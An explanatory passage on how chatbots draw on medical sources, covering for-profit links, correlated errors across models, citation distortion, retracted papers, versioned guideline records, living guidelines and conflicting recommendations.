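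The share of for-profit links ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to 0.8% for Grok, with Gemini at 28%, ChatGPT at 24%, DeepSeek at 8% and Claude at 4%. Some clinics may have appeared because they had designed their pages to attract search traffic. About one in six of the for-profit links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the researchers had not asked about.

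These figures count links, not false statements. A chatbot can cite a clinic while warning against its treatments, or cite a university while giving bad advice. Grok cited the fewest businesses in this study but gave more highly problematic answers in Tiller's audit than expected by chance, though the two studies used different questions and probably different versions of Grok. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That figure probably includes the somewhat problematic answers too, because the published test statistic fits 15 highly problematic answers.

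Topics with a lot of commercial or amateur advice also seem riskier in the audit. Vaccines and cancer together accounted for about 24 of its 124 problematic answers. The other 100 were among the 150 answers on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, a rate of 67%. However, Tiller and colleagues describe chatbots as answering from training data by default, without live access to the web. Their results therefore support grounding in general more than they support any particular list of sources.

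Patients asking about stem cells would benefit if chatbots excluded companies that sell the treatment. Chatbots could do this without relying on the government alone. Research institutions supplied 49.1% of the links in the Simon Fraser study, but a rule like America.gov's would exclude most of those along with the clinics' links, leaving fewer than 200 of 5,025. For a question about vaccines and autism, the same rule would allow the CDC's new page.

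## How one mistake in a source reaches many answers

When the CDC changed its page on autism, any chatbot that relied on the page would have picked up the same mistake at the same time. This is a shared error, which many answers, models or users have in common because they rely on the same source. Shared errors affect many people at once, and a second opinion is less likely to reveal them, though they aren't necessarily more common than other errors.

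### The same average with a different spread

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and each has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. On average, 50 of them will get one. If the errors are independent, because each answer contains its own random slips, the number will nearly always be close to 50. Its standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

Now suppose that every answer comes from one guideline, which has a 5% chance of being wrong on this question. Either nobody gets a wrong answer or all 1,000 people do. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is

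1,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* is the number of users, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two answers, the standard deviation is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

| Correlation between errors | Average number of wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
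| 0.3 | 50 | 120 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the spread, because 1,000 users form nearly half a million pairs.

A patient who asks one question faces the same 5% risk in every row. How the errors are spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. A hospital can probably cope if a few of its patients on a blood thinner get the wrong dose, but not if all of them do. The spread also affects whether anyone notices the errors, because people who compare answers will find that scattered errors make them disagree.

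### What a second opinion is worth

On a yes-or-no question, two models with independent 5% error rates would disagree 9.5% of the time and both be wrong 0.25% of the time. Only about 0.3% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, so agreement would be strong evidence that an answer was right. A majority vote of three such models would have an error rate of 0.7%. But if all three always followed the same document, they would always agree and the error rate would stay at 5%.

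Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases between these two. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. Both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

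The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on non-medical claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

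*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

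Some of this similarity may come from the questions. A strong model makes few mistakes, and those may be mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of about 12,000 questions. On some of these they all chose the same option, so the answer key may be wrong for those questions.

Voting doesn't remove mistakes that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models must have lowered the vote's score, but independent mistakes would largely have cancelled out. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026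 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two votes.

A user could instead ask one model the question in two opposite forms. If it agrees both that a treatment helps and that it doesn't, one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this idea to detect some shared errors without an answer key. However, a model that follows a clear but mistaken guideline would probably pass the check, because it would consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

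### Whether shared documents make agreement less useful

None of these measurements compares the same models with and without retrieval, and there seems to be no direct test of whether shared sources raise the correlation. They should raise it whenever models follow the passages they receive. But grounding also reduces the total number of mistakes, so it doesn't necessarily produce more shared ones.

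In the earlier worked example, the model was right on 81.8% of questions from memory and on 95% when it followed the guideline. Suppose two such models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their errors from memory have a correlation of 0.3, in line with measurements by Gorbett and colleagues.

| | Both answer from memory | Both follow the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.3 | 1 |
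| Questions on which both are wrong | 78 | 50 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 209 | 0 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 9.9% | 5.0% |

Grounding raises the correlation to its maximum, yet the models are wrong together less often. It would increase their joint mistakes only if the correlation between their memories were below about 0.11. The disadvantage is that users lose the warning they get when models answering from memory disagree, which happens on 209 questions. Nothing in the grounded models' answers shows which 50 are wrong.

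Giving the second model a different guideline helps only if the two guidelines don't depend on the same evidence. The American and European guidelines on pentoxifylline, for example, depended partly on the same evidence.

### How claims spread through medical journals

Mistakes also spread from one medical paper to another, and did so long before chatbots. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them.

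Four influential papers, all from the same laboratory, reported data supporting the claim, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Two of the six critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, and that laboratory never cited one of the two again.

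Review articles then spread the claim further. Greenberg traced the chains of citations linking papers that supported it, and found that 63% of the chains passed through a single review and 95% through at least one of four reviews by the same research group. Some statements also became more definite as later papers cited them. One paper proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it as showing that they came first.

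Greenberg's analysis shows that belief in the claim was stronger than the evidence justified, not that the claim was false. A retrieval system searching this literature could return many papers that seem to confirm each other but depend largely on one laboratory. This would especially mislead a model that gives repeated information extra weight, as the models did when Schuster and colleagues showed them the same table twice.

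Citations can also make a treatment look better supported than it is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's method to surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the surgery cited each other heavily, but a paper questioning whether it worked received only two citations in the network.

Claims can also persist after they are directly contradicted. Tatsioni and colleagues checked how later articles treated the two studies suggesting that vitamin E protects the heart. In 1997, 77% of the articles citing those studies were favourable to vitamin E. A large trial published in 2000 found no benefit, but 50% of the citing articles were still favourable in 2005. For the claim that beta-carotene protects against cancer, 62.5% of citing articles were still favourable in 2006, a decade after trials had contradicted it.

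These percentages don't describe the whole literature, because authors who cite an old study are more likely to defend it. There was some correction in the journals. By 2006 citations to the vitamin E studies had fallen to 20% of their peak, compared with 55% for all articles published in the same journal and year. Articles that also cited the contradicting trial were much less favourable. But a search filter that ranks recent documents higher would still put a favourable article from 2005 above the trial from 2000.

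### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

A retraction is a journal's public withdrawal of a paper, often because of misconduct or a serious error. Retractions should be the corrections most likely to reach chatbots.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 well-publicised papers, most of them retracted and the rest with corrections or other serious concerns. They gave GPT-4o mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to assess the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the relevant problem.

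They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive. One of the claims concerned a supposed early species of cheetah, known only from a forged fossil. A retracted claim can still be true, so some of the positive answers may have been right. The model was more careful about prominent health topics. It expressed doubt every time about five of the claims, three of which concerned COVID-19.

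That model had no access to the web, and neither did the three open-weight models tested in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026). When asked directly about 161 well-known retracted papers, each model wrongly classified 82% to 88% as not retracted. GPT-OSS-120B misclassified 132. Gemma 3 correctly identified three of those as retracted and DeepSeek R1 identified another four, so checking with both models would have revealed only 7 of the 132 mistakes. If the models' errors had been independent, this check would have revealed about 34.

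Web search helps AI tools catch retracted papers, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. Each tool's overviews of the subject included between 2 and 8 of the papers without a warning. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five of the researchers' tasks correctly for 8 papers. Three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did this for none. The researchers suggest that some of these tools may rely on databases that are rarely updated.

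A model can be right to name a retracted paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked models which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells, and the retracted paper was the correct answer. The better test is whether the model warned that the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers and pointed out about 46 retractions, while Grok 3 used them in 69 and pointed out 32. DeepSeek used only one, mainly because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

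The problem still occurs. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper that a journal had retracted in 2017 and did not mention the retraction. This single example doesn't show how often current models make the mistake.

Chatbots aren't good at checking a reference list for retracted papers either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his sound ones. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other authors called J. Boldt, so Joachim Boldt's reputation may have influenced their answers.

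An average score can hide these failures. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on the share of their supporting citations that are free of unflagged retracted papers. It estimates that a system citing widely from biomedical databases would often score about 0.998, because retractions are rare. A system could get that score and still cite the same retracted paper to every user who asked a certain question.

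### Citations and readers' trust

A citation can help readers find a mistake, but it can also make them less likely to look. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), researchers invited people to ask a question-answering website whatever they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others taken at random from earlier users' questions. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

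Trust was lower among people who checked the citations. This could be because they found problems, or because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check. Checking is best at catching citations that don't support the answer. If the source itself is wrong, checking it may increase a reader's trust in the wrong answer, though the experiment didn't test this.

It's also unclear whether supplied documents make models state wrong answers with more confidence. To find out, researchers would need to compare how certain a model sounds when it gives the same wrong answer with and without a supporting document. A model can sound too confident because it missed a change in a recommendation's certainty, as Qwen3-4B sometimes did, but that doesn't show that the document made the model more certain.

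### When a shared source is an advantage

The main advantage of a shared source is that its issuer can correct it once for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask the same question for ten years. If errors are scattered and 5% of answers are wrong, 50 people get a wrong answer each month, or 6,000 over the ten years, and no single correction would prevent these. If all the answers instead rely on one source that has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected total is also 6,000 if nobody corrects the source. If a correction takes *D* months, the expected total falls to 50 × *D*.

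A misprint that the issuer fixes within a month would produce an expected 50 wrong answers, and an error that lasts a year would produce 600. But the reversed cancer practices had been in use for a median of nine years before a trial overturned them. An error that lasts nine years would produce an expected 5,400 wrong answers, hardly fewer than scattered errors would.

The calculation also assumes that a correction reaches every answer immediately. This often doesn't happen after a retraction, because the claim survives in other papers, old copies of the index and the models' memories. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on topics outside medicine and found that several repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims. Central control is also risky because one bad edit reaches everyone as easily as a correction does.

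A shared source is therefore most useful when people are likely to discover its mistakes quickly and chatbots read the current version. Scattered errors are better when users compare answers, when harm rises steeply with the number of people affected, or when a shared mistake would go unnoticed for years. Uniform advice can delay discovery, because if every doctor gives the same treatment, nobody can compare those patients with similar ones who went without it.

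In practice, though, giving up a shared source usually changes the number of errors as well as how scattered they are. In the worked example, answering from memory gave 182 wrong answers per 1,000, compared with an average of 50 from following the guideline. Even if the errors from memory were completely scattered, the guideline would be the worse choice only if each wrong answer did more than 3.6 times as much harm when everyone received it. People using the same model would also often get the same mistakes, so the errors from memory wouldn't be completely scattered.

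## Keeping a record of revisions

An issuer can correct a shared mistake once for everyone, but the correction helps only if it reaches the chatbots that rely on the source. Ideally it would also reach the people those chatbots have already misinformed. An ordinary index makes both difficult because it stores passages without a dependable record of which ones are still in force. A better system would store each recommendation with its history.

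### What the system would store

Each record would cover a single recommendation, because the parts of a guideline go out of date at different rates. It would list the issuer, the exact wording, the patients covered, the recommendation's strength and certainty, and a status such as current, under review, superseded or withdrawn. It would also need the dates of publication and of the last literature search, because a newly updated guideline can contain advice that nobody has re-examined for years.

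Each record would link to the recommendation it replaced and to the trials and reviews behind it. If a journal retracted one of those trials, the system could find every recommendation that depended on it. A person would then have to decide whether the remaining trials supported the advice well enough to keep it.

The system would receive notice of changes through feeds. According to McFarlane and colleagues, the NICE staff who maintained the COVID-19 guidelines watched for relevant new studies, changes in policy or law, drug withdrawals and safety notices, and data showing that the disease had changed. A chatbot's developers could follow similar feeds and add retraction notices, which AI tools with web search often miss.

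Feeds don't always supply the links between versions. The Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2022), a short notice announcing its new aspirin advice, directs readers to the full document, where they can learn that it replaces the 2016 version. Guan and colleagues had to reconstruct such links to build TempoMed-Bench. Using a language model to read 23,195 candidate papers, they found an earlier version from the same society for 2,920 guidelines. Adding a search of similar articles raised the total to 3,411, so the first pass had missed at least one in seven of the guidelines with a known predecessor.

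### The aspirin advice from 2016 to 2022

Suppose the 62-year-old woman who asked about aspirin has a 12% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and no particular risk of bleeding. These two records would apply to her, one before the revision and one after.

| Field | 2016 record | 2022 record |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | US Preventive Services Task Force | US Preventive Services Task Force |
| Published | 11 April 2016 | 26 April 2022 |
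| Covers | Ages 60 to 69, ten-year risk of 10% or more | Ages 60 and over |
| Advice | Starting aspirin is an individual decision | Do not start aspirin |
| Strength | C | D |
| Certainty | Moderate, of a small net benefit | Moderate, of no net benefit |
| Replaces | 2009 advice on heart disease, 2007 advice on bowel cancer | 2016 advice for ages 60 to 69 and for 70 and over |
| Status | Superseded 26 April 2022 | Current |

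In 2018, a chatbot using the first record would have told her that the decision was hers, and that she was more likely to benefit if she expected to live at least ten more years and was willing to take aspirin daily for that long. With the second record, it would tell her not to start taking aspirin, because at her age the harm from bleeding cancels out the benefit. The certainty is "moderate" in both records, so a system that checked only that field would not have detected the change.

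The new records don't match the old ones one for one. The US Preventive Services Task Force made four recommendations in 2016 and two in 2022, with different age limits.

| Age, with a ten-year risk of 10% or more | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | Insufficient evidence (I) | Individual decision (C) |
| 50 to 59 | Start aspirin (B) | Individual decision (C) |
| 60 to 69 | Individual decision (C) | Do not start (D) |
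| 70 and over | Insufficient evidence (I) | Do not start (D) |

The status field would have been useful well before 2022. The US Preventive Services Task Force published its final research plan for the update in May 2020 and a draft of the new advice in October 2021. For nearly two years, a chatbot could have told users that the 2016 advice was under review. But a feed of published studies would have missed some of the evidence. The later follow-up of the Women's Health Study, which undermined the claim about bowel cancer, reached the panel in November 2020 as a written communication from a researcher.

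### Finding and correcting earlier answers

To correct past answers, the system needs a log that stores each answer with its date and the records behind it. When the Task Force replaced its advice in 2022, a search of the log would have found every answer that relied on any of the four old records. An invented log might have produced these results:

| Earlier answer | Record used | Result in April 2022 |
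|---|---|---|
| 2018, woman of 62, told the decision was hers | 2016, ages 60 to 69 | Flagged: the advice is now not to start |
| 2019, man of 54, told to start | 2016, ages 50 to 59 | Flagged: now an individual decision, and bowel cancer is no longer a reason |
| 2020, woman of 45, told the evidence was insufficient | 2016, under 50 | Flagged: now an individual decision |
| 2020, man who has had a heart attack | A cardiology guideline | Not flagged: neither Task Force statement covers him |
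| 2021, woman of 66, answered from memory | None | Not found, even if the answer was wrong |

A correction needs as much care as the original answer. By April 2022 the woman in the first row might have been taking aspirin for four years, and a message telling her to stop would misapply the new advice, which covers only starting. The US Preventive Services Task Force tells people who already take aspirin to discuss it with a clinician, and suggests that stopping at around 75 may be reasonable. To write a suitable message, the system would have to know her age and whether she had started, so it would have to keep health information about her for years. If she had asked anonymously, the system couldn't contact her.

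Developers would also have to decide when an answer counts as relying on a record. If they logged only the passages a model cites, they would miss some answers, because models sometimes cite the wrong source. Logging every passage supplied to the model would flag too many answers, because many of the passages a search returns are irrelevant. Developers could log the supplied passages, ask the model each flagged question again with the current record, and contact people only if the answer has changed in a way that matters.

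The number of changes could be large. NICE updated or withdrew its COVID-19 recommendations 954 times in two and a half years, about once a day. McFarlane and colleagues classed 163 of these changes as minor, such as a new hyperlink or clearer wording. Even some "major" updates added new studies without altering the advice. Records should therefore give the reason for each change, so that a corrected link doesn't set off thousands of messages.

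### Retrieving the version in force

With dated records, the system can select the right version by a simple rule. For a question about time *T*, it uses a record only if

date published ≤ *T* < date replaced

*T* is today for the woman deciding now, but it is 2019 for a doctor reviewing a patient's treatment from that year, so the doctor's correct source is the advice that has since been superseded.

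When someone asks what to do now, it's probably safer to exclude old versions than to label them, because models given both the old advice and the new evidence often leave out part of the revision. Labels are better for questions about what has changed. Each record would need to contain its own label, since a notice at the top of a web page can be lost when software splits the page into passages.

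In the earlier test of seven models on newly revised guidelines, supplying the current edition raised the average score by about 10 points more than web search did. A search that always found that edition might gain roughly as much. Excluding the old edition matters too, because every model did worse with it than with no document.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tested time-aware retrieval more directly and found that using documents' dates helped as long as the dates were reliable. Dates on single recommendations should be reliable more often than dates on whole guidelines.

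Guan and colleagues tested general search tools, which had no such records. With the better tool, GPT-5 still answered only about half of the questions on earlier guidance correctly. A lookup by date should help most with these questions, because the model would no longer have to work out which edition applied. None of these tests covers a complete system with linked records and a log of past answers, so the benefit of the whole design is still an inference.

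### Living guidelines and living reviews

Even good records can be no more current than the issuer's advice. A living guideline shortens the delay between new evidence and revised advice, because its issuer keeps searching for evidence and revises single recommendations as needed instead of replacing the whole document every few years. A living systematic review updates a summary of studies in the same way.

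The potential gain is large. In the earlier illustration, evidence overturned 3% of recommendations a year and the guideline was five years behind, so 14.0% of its advice was out of date even with an index refreshed monthly. If the guideline were only six months behind, the share would be

1 − *e*^(−0.03 × 0.54) ≈ 1.6%

A well-run living guideline can realistically incorporate new evidence within six months. In *Living clinical guidelines for stroke*, English, Hill and colleagues (2022) describe the Australian and New Zealand stroke guidelines, which they help to produce. The project team has reviewed new studies every month since 2018. In May 2019 a trial showed that a clot-dissolving drug could help some patients up to nine hours after a stroke, and by November the guidelines included an officially approved new recommendation. Readers can see every previous version of each recommendation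 on the guidelines' website, so part of the record described above is already in everyday use.

This advice has stayed stable despite frequent checking. The 2017 edition contained 392 recommendations, and over about the next four years the team revised 19 and added 16. Only one changed direction, from a weak recommendation in favour to a weak one against, and none changed more than once. The most significant revision concerned SSRIs, a group of antidepressants that doctors had used to reduce disability after a stroke. Large new trials found no such benefit and a small risk of harm, so the guidelines stopped recommending them routinely for this purpose.

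Living reviews have a weaker record. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports that 13 of the 25 reviews had never been updated as of June 2023. The researchers compared 16 of the reviews with a maintained list of trials and found that 119 of 241 relevant trials were missing, most of which had come out after the latest version of the review. The review authors they interviewed thought their conclusions were still current, but six of the 12 updated reviews reported that the update had changed the conclusion. For ordinary Cochrane reviews, the figure was 9% or less.

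The label "living" therefore doesn't reliably show that a review is still being updated. Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 76 living reviews in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. Among those with a fixed schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 carried a notice that updates had stopped. Under a reporting standard, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, authors should now state when they plan to stop updating a review, or that they have no such plan. A chatbot should still judge how current a review is by the date of its last search.

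Traditional methods are slow as well. *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations* gives one to two years as the usual time to produce a WHO guideline on maternal and newborn health, and *The automation of relevant trial registration screening for systematic review updates* gives an average of 463 days for a systematic review. The available figures measure different parts of the process:

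| Document | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| NICE COVID-19 guidelines | Decision to update, to publication | 29 days (average) |
| Australian stroke guidelines | Start of an update, to submission for approval | About 6 months (median) |
| Cochrane COVID-19 living reviews | Literature search, to publication | 152 days (median) |
| Ordinary WHO guideline | Whole process | 1 to 2 years |
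| Ordinary systematic review | Whole process | 463 days (average) |

The NICE figure is slightly uncertain because in their text McFarlane and colleagues count from the decision to update, but in their results table they count from the first sign that an update might be needed. NICE also had a standing panel of experts and reused other organisations' data during the pandemic, which would be hard to arrange for every subject.

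### What continual updating costs

An ordinary systematic review takes an average of 881 person-hours. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six living reviews and found that each took between five minutes and 32 hours of its authors' time a month. At 32 hours a month, a little over two years of updates would take as much work as a new review. Most months would need much less, but the figures probably leave out some of the heaviest work, because only one team formally republished its review during the study.

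English and colleagues expect continual updating of the stroke guidelines to cost about as much in total as a full update every five years, though this is the producers' early impression, not the result of a costing study. *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of the same guidelines, found that the workload was heavier and less predictable, and that 69% of users trusted the guidelines more than the previous static versions. The number of users roughly tripled between 2016 and 2020, but the guidelines moved to a new online platform in 2017, so continual updating may not explain the growth.

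Issuers could save money by searching less often on topics where little new evidence is appearing. In *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, experts who had worked on the stroke guidelines made 57 assessments of how often to search for evidence on particular topics. Only 5% favoured monthly searches, while 30% favoured yearly ones. AI could also reduce the work, though so far researchers have mostly used it to extract data and judge the quality of trials. Natarajan and colleagues report that only one of 34 tools in a recent review helped with publishing updates. Publishing caused serious delays at Cochrane, where none of the 13 versions submitted after October 2021 came out within three months.

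### Showing how the evidence has moved

A chatbot can also show readers how research on a question has changed over time. *MedSEBA* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) describes a prototype that does this. Vladika and Matthes also worked on the test that used changed Cochrane verdicts.

MedSEBA turns a question into a PubMed search, takes the top 50 results, and keeps the 20 papers closest in meaning to the question. GPT-4o then writes a summary with citations and labels each paper as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither. One chart shows the number of supporting and refuting papers for each year, and another shows how often each paper has been cited. The system runs a new search for each question because a stored copy of PubMed would go out of date.

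The evaluation measured whether people liked the system. Ten of the researchers' colleagues, two with medical degrees and eight studying computer science, each tried at least three questions. They gave it 81.7 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, where 68 is a common benchmark. Eight of the ten found the labels sensible. The study didn't compare the system with another or check the answers against a medical standard, so it can't show whether the charts make people's conclusions more accurate.

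The charts could also mislead, because they give each paper equal weight. A 2002 chart of research on hormone therapy and heart disease would probably have shown years of supportive observational studies and one large trial against them. The trial was right, but it would have looked like an outlier. Citation counts wouldn't necessarily correct this, since papers can go on citing a mistaken claim for years. A more useful chart would separate randomised trials from other studies and show their size.

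### When the newest version is worse

A system that always prefers the latest version will also adopt bad revisions, as the CDC's page on autism shows. A more recent dispute concerns the Task Force's draft recommendation on cervical cancer screening, which its previous members had written. The Task Force took up the draft in November 2026, when it met to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), drawing on reporting by the *Washington Post*, reports that some members said health department officials had edited the recommendation, in part by removing references to race and ethnicity. Members asked whether the text could go back for public comment and were told that the changes were editorial.

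AcademyHealth argues that the public can't judge the edits without seeing the original and final texts side by side. A revision log could provide this comparison if it stored the public draft as a separate version, though it wouldn't show which text was better.

When a revision reverses earlier advice without a new evidence review, the system could also keep using the old version until a person has examined the change. This rule would have stopped the CDC's new page from replacing the old one automatically. But it would also delay urgent warnings, because regulators sometimes have to act on a dangerous drug before a full review is complete. An exception for safety warnings would prevent that delay, but it would also let the CDC's page through, because the page is framed as a warning about vaccine safety. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide whether to accept the revision.

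Updates made in good faith can introduce errors too. Each time researchers repeat a statistical test as data accumulate, they have another chance of a false positive. If they test a useless treatment at the usual 5% threshold after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 14%. Natarajan and colleagues describe methods that correct for this, and note that the correction matters most when a living review directly triggers changes in recommendations.

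### Mistakes that nobody has corrected

People can use a revision log to find answers that relied on outdated advice, but only after someone has updated the advice. In 1988 the record for flecainide would have been marked as current, with links to sound research on extra heartbeats. Nobody checking the log would have had a reason to flag it until the CAST trial showed that the drug raised the death rate.

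Guidance can go unrevised for years after the need for revision is known. AcademyHealth notes that a Task Force draft on vitamin D and calcium has been pending since 2024 and was not on the agenda in November 2026. A chatbot could at least tell users that a replacement is on the way.

The record can only help people decide where to look for errors that nobody suspects. Its links to evidence would let developers list every recommendation that rests on expert opinion, a single small trial or a surrogate outcome. Those recommendations are more likely than average to be wrong, but most may still be right, and the record can't show which ones are wrong.

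## Showing disagreement and deciding when to depart from a source

A second source can sometimes reveal an error that nobody has corrected, which a revision record can't do. If two guideline bodies give opposite advice about the same patient, either at least one of them is wrong or the evidence doesn't settle the question. A chatbot that detects the conflict then has to decide what to tell the user.

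### Separating real conflicts from differences of scope

Two passages can give different numbers without disagreeing. *ConflictRAG* (2026), a paper on a system that looks for contradictions before it answers, gives the example of a search that returns a vitamin D intake of 400 IU (international units) from 2010 and 600 to 800 IU from 2020. All three numbers could be current despite the different dates, because US recommendations are 400 IU a day for infants, 600 for most other people and 800 for those over 70. A system that always chose the newest figure could give a baby's parents the wrong dose.

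To avoid this, a system can turn each passage into a short record listing the patients, the treatment and dose, the outcome, the direction of the advice, its certainty and its date. It then compares the records field by field:

- If the patients or doses differ, both passages may be right, and the system should use the one that fits the user.
- If one issuer wrote both passages at different times, the later one normally replaces the earlier.
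- If the outcomes differ, each passage may be right about its own outcome.
- If everything matches except the direction of the advice, the conflict is real.

When sources disagree, it is easy to overlook that they may be considering different outcomes. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* describes two 2023 guidelines that contradict each other on empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, for people with reduced kidney function. Different outcomes could explain a dispute like this, because the drug lowers blood sugar less when the kidneys work poorly but can still protect the heart and kidneys.

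Some conflicts remain after this comparison. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute over ME/CFS, a chronic illness that causes severe exhaustion. In 2021 NICE reversed its earlier guidance and advised against graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps. It also advised against cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as a main treatment. IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates treatments, reported a short-term benefit from CBT. Both had examined the same data from PACE, a British trial.

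The two positions on CBT are partly compatible, since a therapy can help a little for a while without being a suitable main treatment. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust one trial, PACE. Its patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated much of their own improvement. They also didn't have to get worse after exertion to qualify for the trial, although NICE now requires this symptom for a diagnosis. A chatbot that explained this would be more useful than one that only reported that NICE and IQWiG disagree.

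### Counting evidence instead of guidelines

When guidelines disagree, it's tempting to side with the majority. Suppose five guidelines recommend a treatment and one advises against it. Before reading any of them, we think the treatment is as likely to work as not, and each independent body of evidence has an 80% chance of pointing the right way. Each one then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 in the direction it points. With *a* independent bodies of evidence in favour and *b* against, the odds that the treatment works are

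4^(*a* − *b*) to 1

| What the six guidelines rest on | For | Against | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate bodies of evidence | 5 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Three bodies of evidence | 2 | 1 | 80% |
| Two bodies of evidence | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In every row, five guidelines are favourable and one is unfavourable. If all five rest on the same trial, they provide no more evidence than one would.

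To group guidelines by evidence, a system needs the list of trials behind each recommendation. The list has to include the trials within any systematic reviews a guideline cites, because two panels can cite different reviews of the same trials. A simple measure of overlap is the number of trials that both guidelines use, divided by the number that either uses. If one guideline uses eight trials and another uses ten, and six are the same, the overlap is 6 / 12, or 50%. Weighting the trials by size would be better, since a single large trial may supply most of the patients.

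Having several panels read the same trial helps, because each has a chance to spot a flaw in it. But grouping can't settle the dispute between NICE and IQWiG, which disagree about how to interpret the same evidence.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Another approach is to give more weight to sources that have been right before. Checking each source's record by hand takes a lot of work, so Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimated reliability from agreement between sources. Their system asks every source the same test questions and starts by giving all of them equal weight. It takes a weighted vote on each question, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winning answer, and converts the scores into new weights. It repeats these steps until the weights settle. With *N* sources, a source that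 agreed with the vote on a share *w* of the questions gets a weight of

*v* = *N* × *w* − 1

The system worked well on news. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers' verdicts and manual checks. The corresponding figures were 53.9% and 60.6% for a second politician, and 66.0% and 73.8% for a social media account.

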